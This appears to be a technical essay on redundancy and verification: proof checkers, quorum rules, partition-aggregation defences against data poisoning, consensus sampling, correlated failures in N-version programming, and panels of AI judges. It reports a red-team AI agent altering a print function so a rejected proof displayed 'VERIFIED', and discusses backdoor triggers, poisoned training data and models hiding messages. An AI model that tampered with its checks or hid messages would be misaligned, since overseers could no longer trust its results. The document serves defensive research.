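A proof can be valid and still concern the wrong problem. Philipp found this in a solver called Sundance, which ignores commands that withdraw earlier conditions. Suppose a user adds two contradictory conditions, withdraws one of them and then asks whether the remaining conditions have a solution. Sundance reports that there is none and supplies a proof that uses the withdrawn condition. A checker that reads Sundance's version of the problem will accept the proof. To catch the error, the checker has to read the user's original file.

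Mistakes can also occur after the check. One of Philipp's AI agents, assigned to attack the system, changed the function that prints the result. With a certain setting on, the program then printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. The modified program still passed Verus because Verus did not verify the printing code. Philipp fixed this by freezing that code and rejecting any change to it.

The most serious limit is a wrong or incomplete specification. Philipp's specification for one checker requires only that it never accept a false proof. A checker that rejected valid proofs when given a hidden trigger would meet this requirement, as would one that secretly copied its input elsewhere. Verification can't reveal such omissions, because the program meets the specification.

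Two checkers don't solve this problem if they share the specification. In Philipp's system, the agents that wrote the second checker worked from the first one's specification, and almost all the agents used the same AI model. Philipp acknowledges that their errors may therefore be related. Using different proof tools limits this risk for the proofs, but the system has no comparable safeguard for the specifications.

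Comparing a specification's consequences with known behaviour can reveal mistakes in it. Philipp's agents did this for a specification of what counts as a solution to a logic program. They worked out the solutions of 958 small programs directly from the specification, and these agreed with an existing solver's answers every time. Such a test can't show that the specification covers everything its users need. For SoftSign, a proof checker would accept the proof that the function never decreases, but someone still has to notice that the specification concerns exact numbers and that the deployed program rounds.

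## Voting rules that tolerate faulty or corrupted members

A proof checker lets a team use members it doesn't trust, but only if they write down their proofs. Most AI models and human reviewers give only an answer or a verdict. A team can still rely on them if it knows how many can be wrong at once, because it can then include enough members to outvote the wrong ones.

### How many members have to agree

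Suppose a team has n verifiers, and all but at most f of them are sound, meaning they never certify a false claim. Under a quorum rule, the team certifies a claim only if at least m members do. If m = f + 1, at least one sound verifier has certified every claim the team certifies, so the claim is true. This doesn't require the verifiers to be independent, and it holds even if the faulty ones conspire.

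Faulty members can also withhold their certificates. To be sure of reaching the quorum on a true claim, the team needs f + 1 sound members that can certify it, and therefore at least 2f + 1 members in all. A team needs three verifiers to tolerate one faulty member and five to tolerate two.

If every verifier errs occasionally, no such limit exists and the team has to work with probabilities. If three verifiers each independently certify a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.02, at least two of them certify a true claim with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. The other entries are calculated the same way.

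| Rule | Certifies a true claim | Certifies a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| One of three | 0.973 | 0.059 |
| Two of three | 0.784 | 0.0012 |
| All three | 0.343 | 0.000008 |

A stricter quorum certifies fewer false claims but also fewer true ones. With 900 true claims and 100 false ones, one-of-three certifies about 876 true claims and six false ones. Two-of-three certifies about 706 true claims and, on average, 0.12 false ones, which is better than a single verifier on both measures. Requiring all three certifies only about 309 true claims. For this mix of claims, two-of-three is the best rule if a false certificate does between about 30 and 3,400 times as much harm as leaving a true claim open.

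The low error rates in the table depend on the verifiers making errors independently. Suppose half of each verifier's errors come from a bug that all three share, so that they all certify the same 1% of false claims. Requiring all three to agree then gives an error rate of at least 0.01, which is 1,250 times the figure in the table. If the verifiers are exact copies, every rule gives the same rates as a single verifier, 0.7 and 0.02. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that quorum systems from distributed computing typically assume a limit on the number of faulty members but don't model the faults that AI validators share.

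*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured the trade-off on a panel of four language models from different families. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, at least three of the four models agreed on 94.2% of the problems, and 98.5% of those answers were right. All four agreed on 85.0% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, even unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models shared errors that no quorum could remove.

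Majority voting works poorly when most members are likely to miss the same fault. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting an error in a proof. At least one spots it 83% of the time, but a majority does so only 16% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that, with language models as reviewers, rejecting a proof if any check found an error worked well, while majority voting barely helped.

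A unanimity rule accepts a proof only if all the reviewers do, so it rejects more proofs, including correct ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this rule with 16 judgments per solution and a limit on how many correct solutions a rule could reject. The unanimity rule caught 82.9% of the wrong solutions in some settings but few or none in most others.

### Training on separate parts of the data

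A team rarely knows how many of its members are faulty, but partition aggregation arranges them so that an attacker can corrupt only a limited number. Levine and Feizi developed the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to change how the trained model behaves.

The claim to certify is that a classifier would give a picture x the same label even if an attacker added or removed up to r training examples. This is hard to prove for an ordinary network, because a single example can affect every weight. Partition aggregation uses many networks instead:

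1. Split the training data into k separate parts, using a rule that looks only at the example itself. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Have all k models label x, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one vote. This holds only if nothing else about the training changes, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds in advance.

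Suppose 50 models vote, with 31 for "cat", 15 for "dog" and four for other labels. The most damaging change turns a vote for "cat" into one for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After seven such changes, "cat" still leads by 24 to 22. An eighth could produce a tie at 23, and "cat" would then win only if the tie rule favoured it. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the label survives r changes under any tie rule when

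n₁ − n₂ > 2r.

Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which may belong to a different part. A margin that covers seven additions therefore covers only three alterations.

The certificate comes entirely from the redundancy, since none of the 50 models has one of its own, and it holds however badly the poisoned models behave. It also applies when an attacker has already made up to seven changes to the data, in which case the clean data would have produced the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the method protects against hidden triggers in the picture, provided they work only if the attacker has poisoned the training data.

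### The cost in accuracy

Each model trains on only one part of the data, which makes it less accurate. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of examples that can be added or removed while the vote's labels for half of the test pictures remain correct and certified.

| Pictures | Parts | One model's accuracy | Vote's accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
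| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | not reached |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |

With k models, the vote can tolerate at most k/2 changes, so using more parts raises this limit. But it also makes the models weaker, and weaker models disagree more, which narrows the voting margins. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the number of changes tolerated. The best result there, nine changes, is only 0.018% of the 50,000 training images.

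Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version labelled 89.02% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the pictures.

These results fit the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Under this conjecture, if even the best learner needs n examples to do a task well, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is optimal to within a constant factor. Large improvements would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples.

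### Letting the parts overlap

The certificate assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up, which is often too pessimistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses overlapping parts to tighten the certificate. The method trains d times as many models and uses each example in d of them, so each model is still trained on about 1/k of the data and each example still affects 1/k of the votes.

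For example, k = 50 and d = 4 give 200 models. Suppose they vote 124 to 60, the same proportions as 31 to 15. Each poisoned example can now change four votes. If all four had gone to the winner, the gap of 64 would narrow by eight, so the label would be safe against seven changes, as before. But suppose at least one of each example's four models already votes for the runner-up. The attacker gains nothing by corrupting that model, so each example narrows the gap by at most six, and the label is safe against ten changes.

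The gains in practice are smaller, because the attacker can pick the examples whose models favour the winner most. With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the share of pictures certified against ten changes from 46.44% to 50.31%, with no loss of accuracy. The number of changes tolerated rose for about 38% of the pictures, by 1.18 on average. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50, which would take about 40 hours on one graphics processor instead of 75 minutes at the speed Levine and Feizi reported.

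### Poisoning certificates in 2025 and 2026

Partition aggregation also assumes that a single poisoned example can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their method, EnsembleCert, computes how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest changes an attacker would need to overturn the ensemble's vote.

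Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. Two switched votes would produce a tie, so the older certificate, which assumes that one changed label can switch a vote, tolerates only one changed label. If switching any one model's vote takes at least 20 changed labels, an attacker needs at least 40 to produce a tie, so the vote tolerates 39. On CIFAR-10, this method with ten parts withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than the older count with 1,000 parts. The exact version applies only to infinitely wide networks and covers only changes to labels.

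Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended partition voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The models vote on each token of the output. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so certifying a single token isn't enough to protect a sentence. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output.

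It is often easier to certify that an output is valid than that it will stay the same. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 31 votes for the winner, 15 for the runner-up and two for a harmful token. Changing eight votes may be enough to change the winner, but the harmful token can't win unless at least 15 votes change. After 14 changes, it has at most 16 votes and the original winner still has at least 17.

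Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an AI agent's tool calls when an attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting among models cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is the extra computation after training, because each answer requires running many models.

Some data can't be split into many useful parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks that classify the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When an attacker could poison both the labels and the links, the data could typically be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any useful certificates remained against even one change.

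Other methods calculate how far poisoned data could shift a single model during training, instead of using voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives sound but possibly incomplete certificates of this kind. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that an earlier exact method was practical only for a few hundred training examples, and that the bounds from an earlier, faster method could become useless within a few training steps.

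### Consensus sampling

Counting votes works when the models choose from a short list. Two models asked for a picture of a horse will almost never produce the same one. Yet an untrustworthy model could hide a secret message in its picture, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient inspection of the picture would reveal it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same output. With k models, of which the user hopes at least s are safe, the algorithm works as follows:

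1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have generated y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The table shows three models. The first two are safe, and the third always gives the unsafe output C. The algorithm uses s = 2.

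| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 39.9% | 59.9% | 0% | 60% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would return C about a third of the time. With R = 10, consensus sampling returns C about 0.25% of the time and abstains 0.6% of the time.

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, so here it is at most 10 × 0.1% = 1%. This holds because each round returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to y. That average can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safest ones. The user doesn't have to know which models are safe or which outputs are unsafe.

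The factor R makes the method suitable only for very rare harms. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gave the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, or tricked by a user into ignoring their safety training. Multiplying that by ten gives 50%, which is too high for the guarantee to be of much use. A safe model should be far less likely to hide a particular message by accident, so the factor matters much less for that harm.

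### When the models don't overlap

The safety guarantee doesn't require a safe majority, but an algorithm that always abstains would also satisfy it. To show that consensus sampling gives answers, Kalai and colleagues assume that most of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap. The overlap between two models is the lower of the two probabilities they give each output, summed over all outputs. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same output. In the example, it is 0.8.

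With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Lowering this below 1% takes 44 rounds, but that also raises the limit on the risk to 44 times the safe models' average. If one safe model always writes "colour" and the other always writes "color", they have no overlap on texts that contain the word. A third model that never produces such texts can then force the algorithm to abstain.

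Small differences in style add up over a long answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the outputs of even models trained by the same method overlapped very little. Overlap is more likely when answers are short and tightly specified, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

Their image experiment avoided the problem by using the same image generator for both safe sources. The third source hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works, rather than as a test against realistic attacks.

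*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it chooses among the rejected outputs. Its upper bound on risk includes the probability of reaching that stage multiplied by the probability that the chosen output is unsafe. When the models barely overlap, the algorithm nearly always reaches that stage, so the bound provides almost no assurance of safety. Kalai and colleagues proved that no method can improve on consensus sampling's worst-case risk without abstaining more often, so a variant that never abstains can't restore the guarantee.

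One proposal is to design models so that their answers overlap more. For instance, several powerful models could each give a short hint to the same small model, which would write a final answer from each hint. The answers would then be more alike, and the small model would be less able to hide anything in them.

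## Why evaluators miss the same things

The error rates calculated for quorum rules depend on the assumption that verifiers err independently. Software engineers once made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which N people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. An experiment in the 1980s found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The theory that explains these joint failures applies to any evaluators who find the same claims difficult.

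### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of the same small anti-missile program. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

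Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, which they compared with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. A version failed if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected, and eight failed together on each of two inputs.

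Voting still helped. The table compares an average version with an average team of three, which fails when at least two of its members fail.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Three versions | 37 |
| Three versions, if failures were independent | about 1 |

A team of three versions failed about one-nineteenth as often as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the team would have been expected to fail less than one six-hundredth as often.

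Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some students made the same mistakes without being misled by the specification. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, all 37 on inputs where the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees differ only in the sixth decimal place, so a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal.

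### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who was a leading proponent of N-version programming, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in the only UCLA experiment they cited that had a published average (though its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult). They also pointed to a later experiment led by NASA, which had 20 versions and used a development method close to the one the critics favoured. One of the critics had taken part in that experiment, and its results were also inconsistent with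 the versions failing independently.

Avizienis and his colleagues also cited their own UCLA study of six versions, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance. Counting identical faults doesn't test whether versions fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the joint failures in the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated, some of them in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA study didn't report how often versions failed together.

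Another objection was that a vote returns a wrong answer only if the faulty versions agree on it. But recounting the 27 programs' votes separately for each of the 241 results left the failure figures unchanged, because each result is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same one necessarily agree. Some systems do treat disagreement as safe. On the Airbus A310, the system that controls the slats and flaps disconnects when the outputs of its two programs differ too much, and a Swedish railway system turns its signals red. A team of evaluators can similarly withhold a certificate when its members disagree.

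The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. It shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independence, but a team can't use it to determine how independent its own evaluators are.

That dependence is hardest to measure where safety matters most. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that two versions fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure, or 95 years at one test per second.

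Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with writing many versions from one specification. One recent project produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, each in a different programming language. Martyn (2026) notes in a mailing-list discussion that the project's author does not claim high dependability, and several language models may share weaknesses just as programmers do. To show that the five implementations fail independently, someone would have to count how often they fail together.

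### Why separate work doesn't give independent errors

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) used a model of how difficult inputs are to explain why programs fail together. The same mathematics applies to evaluators and claims. An evaluator "misses" a claim when it fails to certify a true claim or, when looking for faults, overlooks the fault that makes a claim false.

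Let θ(c) be the difficulty of claim c, meaning the probability that an evaluator chosen at random misses it. Suppose a team chooses two evaluators separately and they work without communicating. For any one claim, their errors are independent, so both miss it with probability θ(c)². To get the probability for a claim chosen at random, we average over all the claims. Let μ be the mean difficulty and σ² its variance. Since the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean,

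P(both miss) = mean of θ² = μ² + σ².

Independence would give only μ². The two are equal only if σ² is zero, which requires every claim that comes up to be equally difficult.

For example, suppose that a method misses 10% of the claims in one half of a list and 50% in the other half. Its mean miss rate is 30%, so independence would predict that two evaluators using it both miss 9%. The actual figure is

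(0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 13%.

The extra 4 percentage points are the variance. Although neither evaluator influences the other, a claim that the first has missed probably comes from the difficult half, so the second misses it with probability 0.13/0.30 = 43% instead of 30%.

Variance can account for most joint failures even when both evaluators are very reliable. Among the 27 programs, two versions chosen at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the mean failure rate accounts for only about 0.5 of those 13, and the variance accounts for the rest.

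Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which no input is difficult for more than 10% of programmers and the average failure rate is 0.02%. If program versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because inputs vary in difficulty, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions.

Adding versions can even make a majority vote less accurate. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, the wrong answer wins a vote among three versions 64.8% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. A search for faults avoids this problem if one report is enough to establish a fault, as in the earlier example of five proof reviewers. But adding evaluators from the same population doesn't help find a fault that everyone in that population is certain to miss.

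The formula gives an average over pairs drawn from a population. A particular pair may do better, and two evaluators can even miss entirely different claims. Using the formula to predict a team's performance also requires σ², which is difficult to estimate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore calls the model essentially conceptual.

### Pairing two different methods

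Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions developed by different methods. What one method finds difficult, the other may find easy, so each needs its own difficulty function. If method A misses claim c with probability θA(c) and method B with probability θB(c), both miss it with probability θA(c)·θB(c). Averaging over the claims gives

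P(both miss) = μA·μB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same claims and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods can do better than independence would predict.

Suppose that A is the method from the earlier example and B is its mirror image, missing 50% of the first half and 10% of the second. For every claim, the probability that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The covariance is −4 percentage points. With more evaluators, the advantage grows:

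| Evaluators | All use method A | If errors were independent | Half use A, half use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.25% |

All the evaluators in this table are equally good on average. With four of them, splitting the work between the two methods cuts the share of missed claims to about a twelfth.

Using different methods doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. Two verifiers with different algorithms may both struggle with large networks, and two auditors from different firms may both lack access to the training data. To make the covariance negative, a team needs methods that tend to fail on different claims.

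### Reading code and running it

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to faults in a single program. Here θA(i) is the probability that technique A misses fault i. The two-method formula then gives the share of faults left after both techniques, if the people using them work separately.

They illustrated it with an earlier experiment on simulated railway-signalling programs, in which two programs each contained eight planted faults. The data cover 27 computer science students who read the code to find the faults and 36 who ran tests. Some faults were much easier to find one way than the other. For example, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

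The table shows the share of faults that two people would be expected to miss.

| | Two code readers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
| Both programs | 24.4% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although the covariance was slightly positive on the first. The deciding question is which technique does better on the faults that A has missed. Adding B beats repeating A exactly when

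mean of θA·θB < mean of θA².

Dividing both sides by A's mean miss rate turns this into a comparison of second checks. In the combined data, if one code reader has missed a fault, another misses it 57% of the time and a tester 44% of the time. A tester is therefore the better second check after a code reader here, even though testers miss more faults overall (48% against 43%).

Mixing A and B is never worse than the average of repeating A and repeating B, because (θA − θB)² can't be negative. So if two applications of A would leave the same share of faults as two of B, one of each leaves a smaller share, unless the two techniques have the same miss rate for every fault. Littlewood and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, a team with several techniques should spread its effort as evenly as possible among them.

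Without those conditions, using two different evaluators can miss more faults than using one of them twice. Suppose A misses 10% of one half of the faults and 20% of the other, while B misses 60% and 50%. The covariance of their miss rates is negative, but using A twice leaves 2.5% of the faults undetected and using each once leaves 8%, because B misses so many in both halves.

Littlewood and colleagues thought they had found another such case in the railway data. They divided the sixteen faults into two classes to predict results for programs with a different mix of faults. Testers were more likely than code readers to find the four faults involving labels for sections of a train's route, while code readers did better on the other twelve. For a program with equal numbers from each class, they predicted that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and that a tester and a code reader would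 miss 19.4%.

But this calculation treats every fault in a class as equally difficult, which hides some of the variance and makes repetition look better than it is. When calculated from the miss rates for individual faults, the figures are about 23.4% for two testers and 19.5% for a mixed pair, so the mixed pair is better after all. Class averages are much easier to collect, but a team that relies on them will tend to underestimate the value of adding a different kind of check.

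These numbers come from students and planted faults, so they don't show how professionals would do. The share of faults found also doesn't measure safety, because some faults cause far more failures than others. Estimating the effect on reliability requires weighting each fault by how often it causes a failure. This weighting doesn't change the formulas, but it may change which pair of techniques is best.

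### How a second argument can lower confidence

Engineers sometimes support one safety claim with two arguments, such as test results and a proof, in what is known as a multi-legged argument. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 2007 that adding the second argument can lower confidence in the claim, even when that argument supports the claim.

A made-up example shows one way this could happen. Suppose that of 1,000 control systems, 600 are safe, 360 have code that breaks the specification, and 40 follow a specification that omits a hazard. The testers judge each system against its specification, so they catch 95% of the systems whose code breaks it but miss omitted hazards. A correct proof is impossible for all 360 systems whose code breaks the specification. For safe systems, the proof is hard and succeeds only half the time. Where the specification omits a hazard, there is less to prove,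 and the proof always succeeds.

| | All systems | Pass the tests | Have a proof | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Code breaks the specification | 360 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification omits a hazard | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Share that is safe | 60% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

A proof alone raises confidence in a system's safety from 60% to 88.2%. But if the system has already passed its tests, a proof lowers confidence from 91.2% to 88.2%. The tests have removed most systems with faulty code, so the main remaining danger is an incomplete specification, and an easy proof is a sign of one.

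The problem comes from the specification both arguments rely on. Suppose the testers instead looked for actual harm and caught 90% of the systems with a hazard the specification omits. Passing the tests would then give 96.5% confidence, and adding a proof would raise it to 98.7%.

### Combining a tested system with a possibly perfect one

An engineer can multiply two numbers without measuring any covariance in one situation, which arose from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station has two systems for shutting down the reactor, and either can do it alone. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary is much simpler and hard-wired.

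Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary software was free of faults. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), it was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, though the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. If the secondary system also failed once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two rates would give one in a million for both failing together, but that would ignore the covariance.

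Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a different number for the simple system. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it has some design fault that would eventually make it fail. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Then

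P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ pA · pB.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, it never fails, so both can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails on every demand where the complex one does.
3. Once pA is known, learning that the simple system is imperfect says nothing about whether the complex one will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

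If pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100, both systems fail on at most one demand in 100,000. The third step would not work with two ordinary failure rates, because when one system fails, that suggests the demand is difficult and the other system is more likely to fail too. Perfection means handling every demand correctly, so the difficulty of a particular demand doesn't matter.

The bound holds only if each system can make the reactor safe on its own and pA describes the demands that will actually occur. It doesn't include hardware breakdowns, which need a separate calculation. It covers only failures to shut down. Unnecessary shutdowns need their own analysis because either system can cause one.

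The same reasoning applies to a team that checks claims with both a search for counterexamples and a verifier. Suppose the search misses 5% of false claims and the verifier has a 1% chance of containing a bug that lets it certify false claims. If the team certifies a claim only when the verifier does and the search finds nothing, a false claim has at most a 0.05% chance of getting through. An attacker who knows the search's weaknesses could choose claims it always misses, which would raise the bound to 1%. The chance of a verifier bug may also be higher than 1%, given that many tools gave faulty answers in the 2026 competition.

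The 0.05% is also an average over two different situations. With 1,000 false claims, there is a 99% chance that the verifier is sound and none gets through, and a 1% chance that it has a bug and about 50 could get through. Checking more claims doesn't spread this risk, because they all depend on the same verifier.

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and uncertainty about them can bring the covariance back. Suppose an assessor thinks the engineers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. If they were careful, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If they were careless, pA is 0.0019 and pB is 0.019. The averages are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the average of the product is

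(0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.0019 × 0.019)/2 ≈ 0.000018,

or almost twice the 0.00001 obtained by multiplying the averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can still calculate a conservative bound from three estimated numbers. Even so, somebody has to justify a figure for the probability that a design is perfect. The evidence might include a formal proof, a record of tests without failures, and good reasons to believe that the specification describes what the system really needs to do.

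## Panels of AI judges

Many claims about an AI system's output, such as that a summary is faithful or that a reply to a patient is kind, have no formal specification, so no verifier can prove them. People can judge them, but slowly, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. They give it a question, one or more answers and instructions, and it returns a verdict of "right" or "wrong", a score, or a choice between two answers. A panel combines several judges by averaging their scores, counting their votes, or giving each judge one aspect to check, such as the arithmetic.

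These verdicts are only estimates, because a certificate needs a proof or a known error rate and a judge provides neither. People can measure the panel's error rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts, much like the earlier test on randomly altered pictures. That rate doesn't certify any particular answer, and it no longer holds once the panel is given a different kind of answer.

### The effective number of judges

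Suppose n judges each score an answer, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With m independent judges, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

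effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number is n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. For ρ = 0.4 it grows very slowly:

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.46 |

Adding judges cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 at ρ = 0.4. Reducing the correlation between judges helps more. At ρ = 0.2, nine judges count as about 3.5 independent ones.

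### How strongly the errors are correlated

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

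All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points. (Kohli identified the best judge from the same labelled answers, which a team without labels couldn't do.)

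Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. This could inflate the correlation, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, it was 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation on the sentence pairs, to 0.456.

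Kohli also found that people's disagreement over an item explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. But models may struggle with items that people find easy, so difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense could explain much more.

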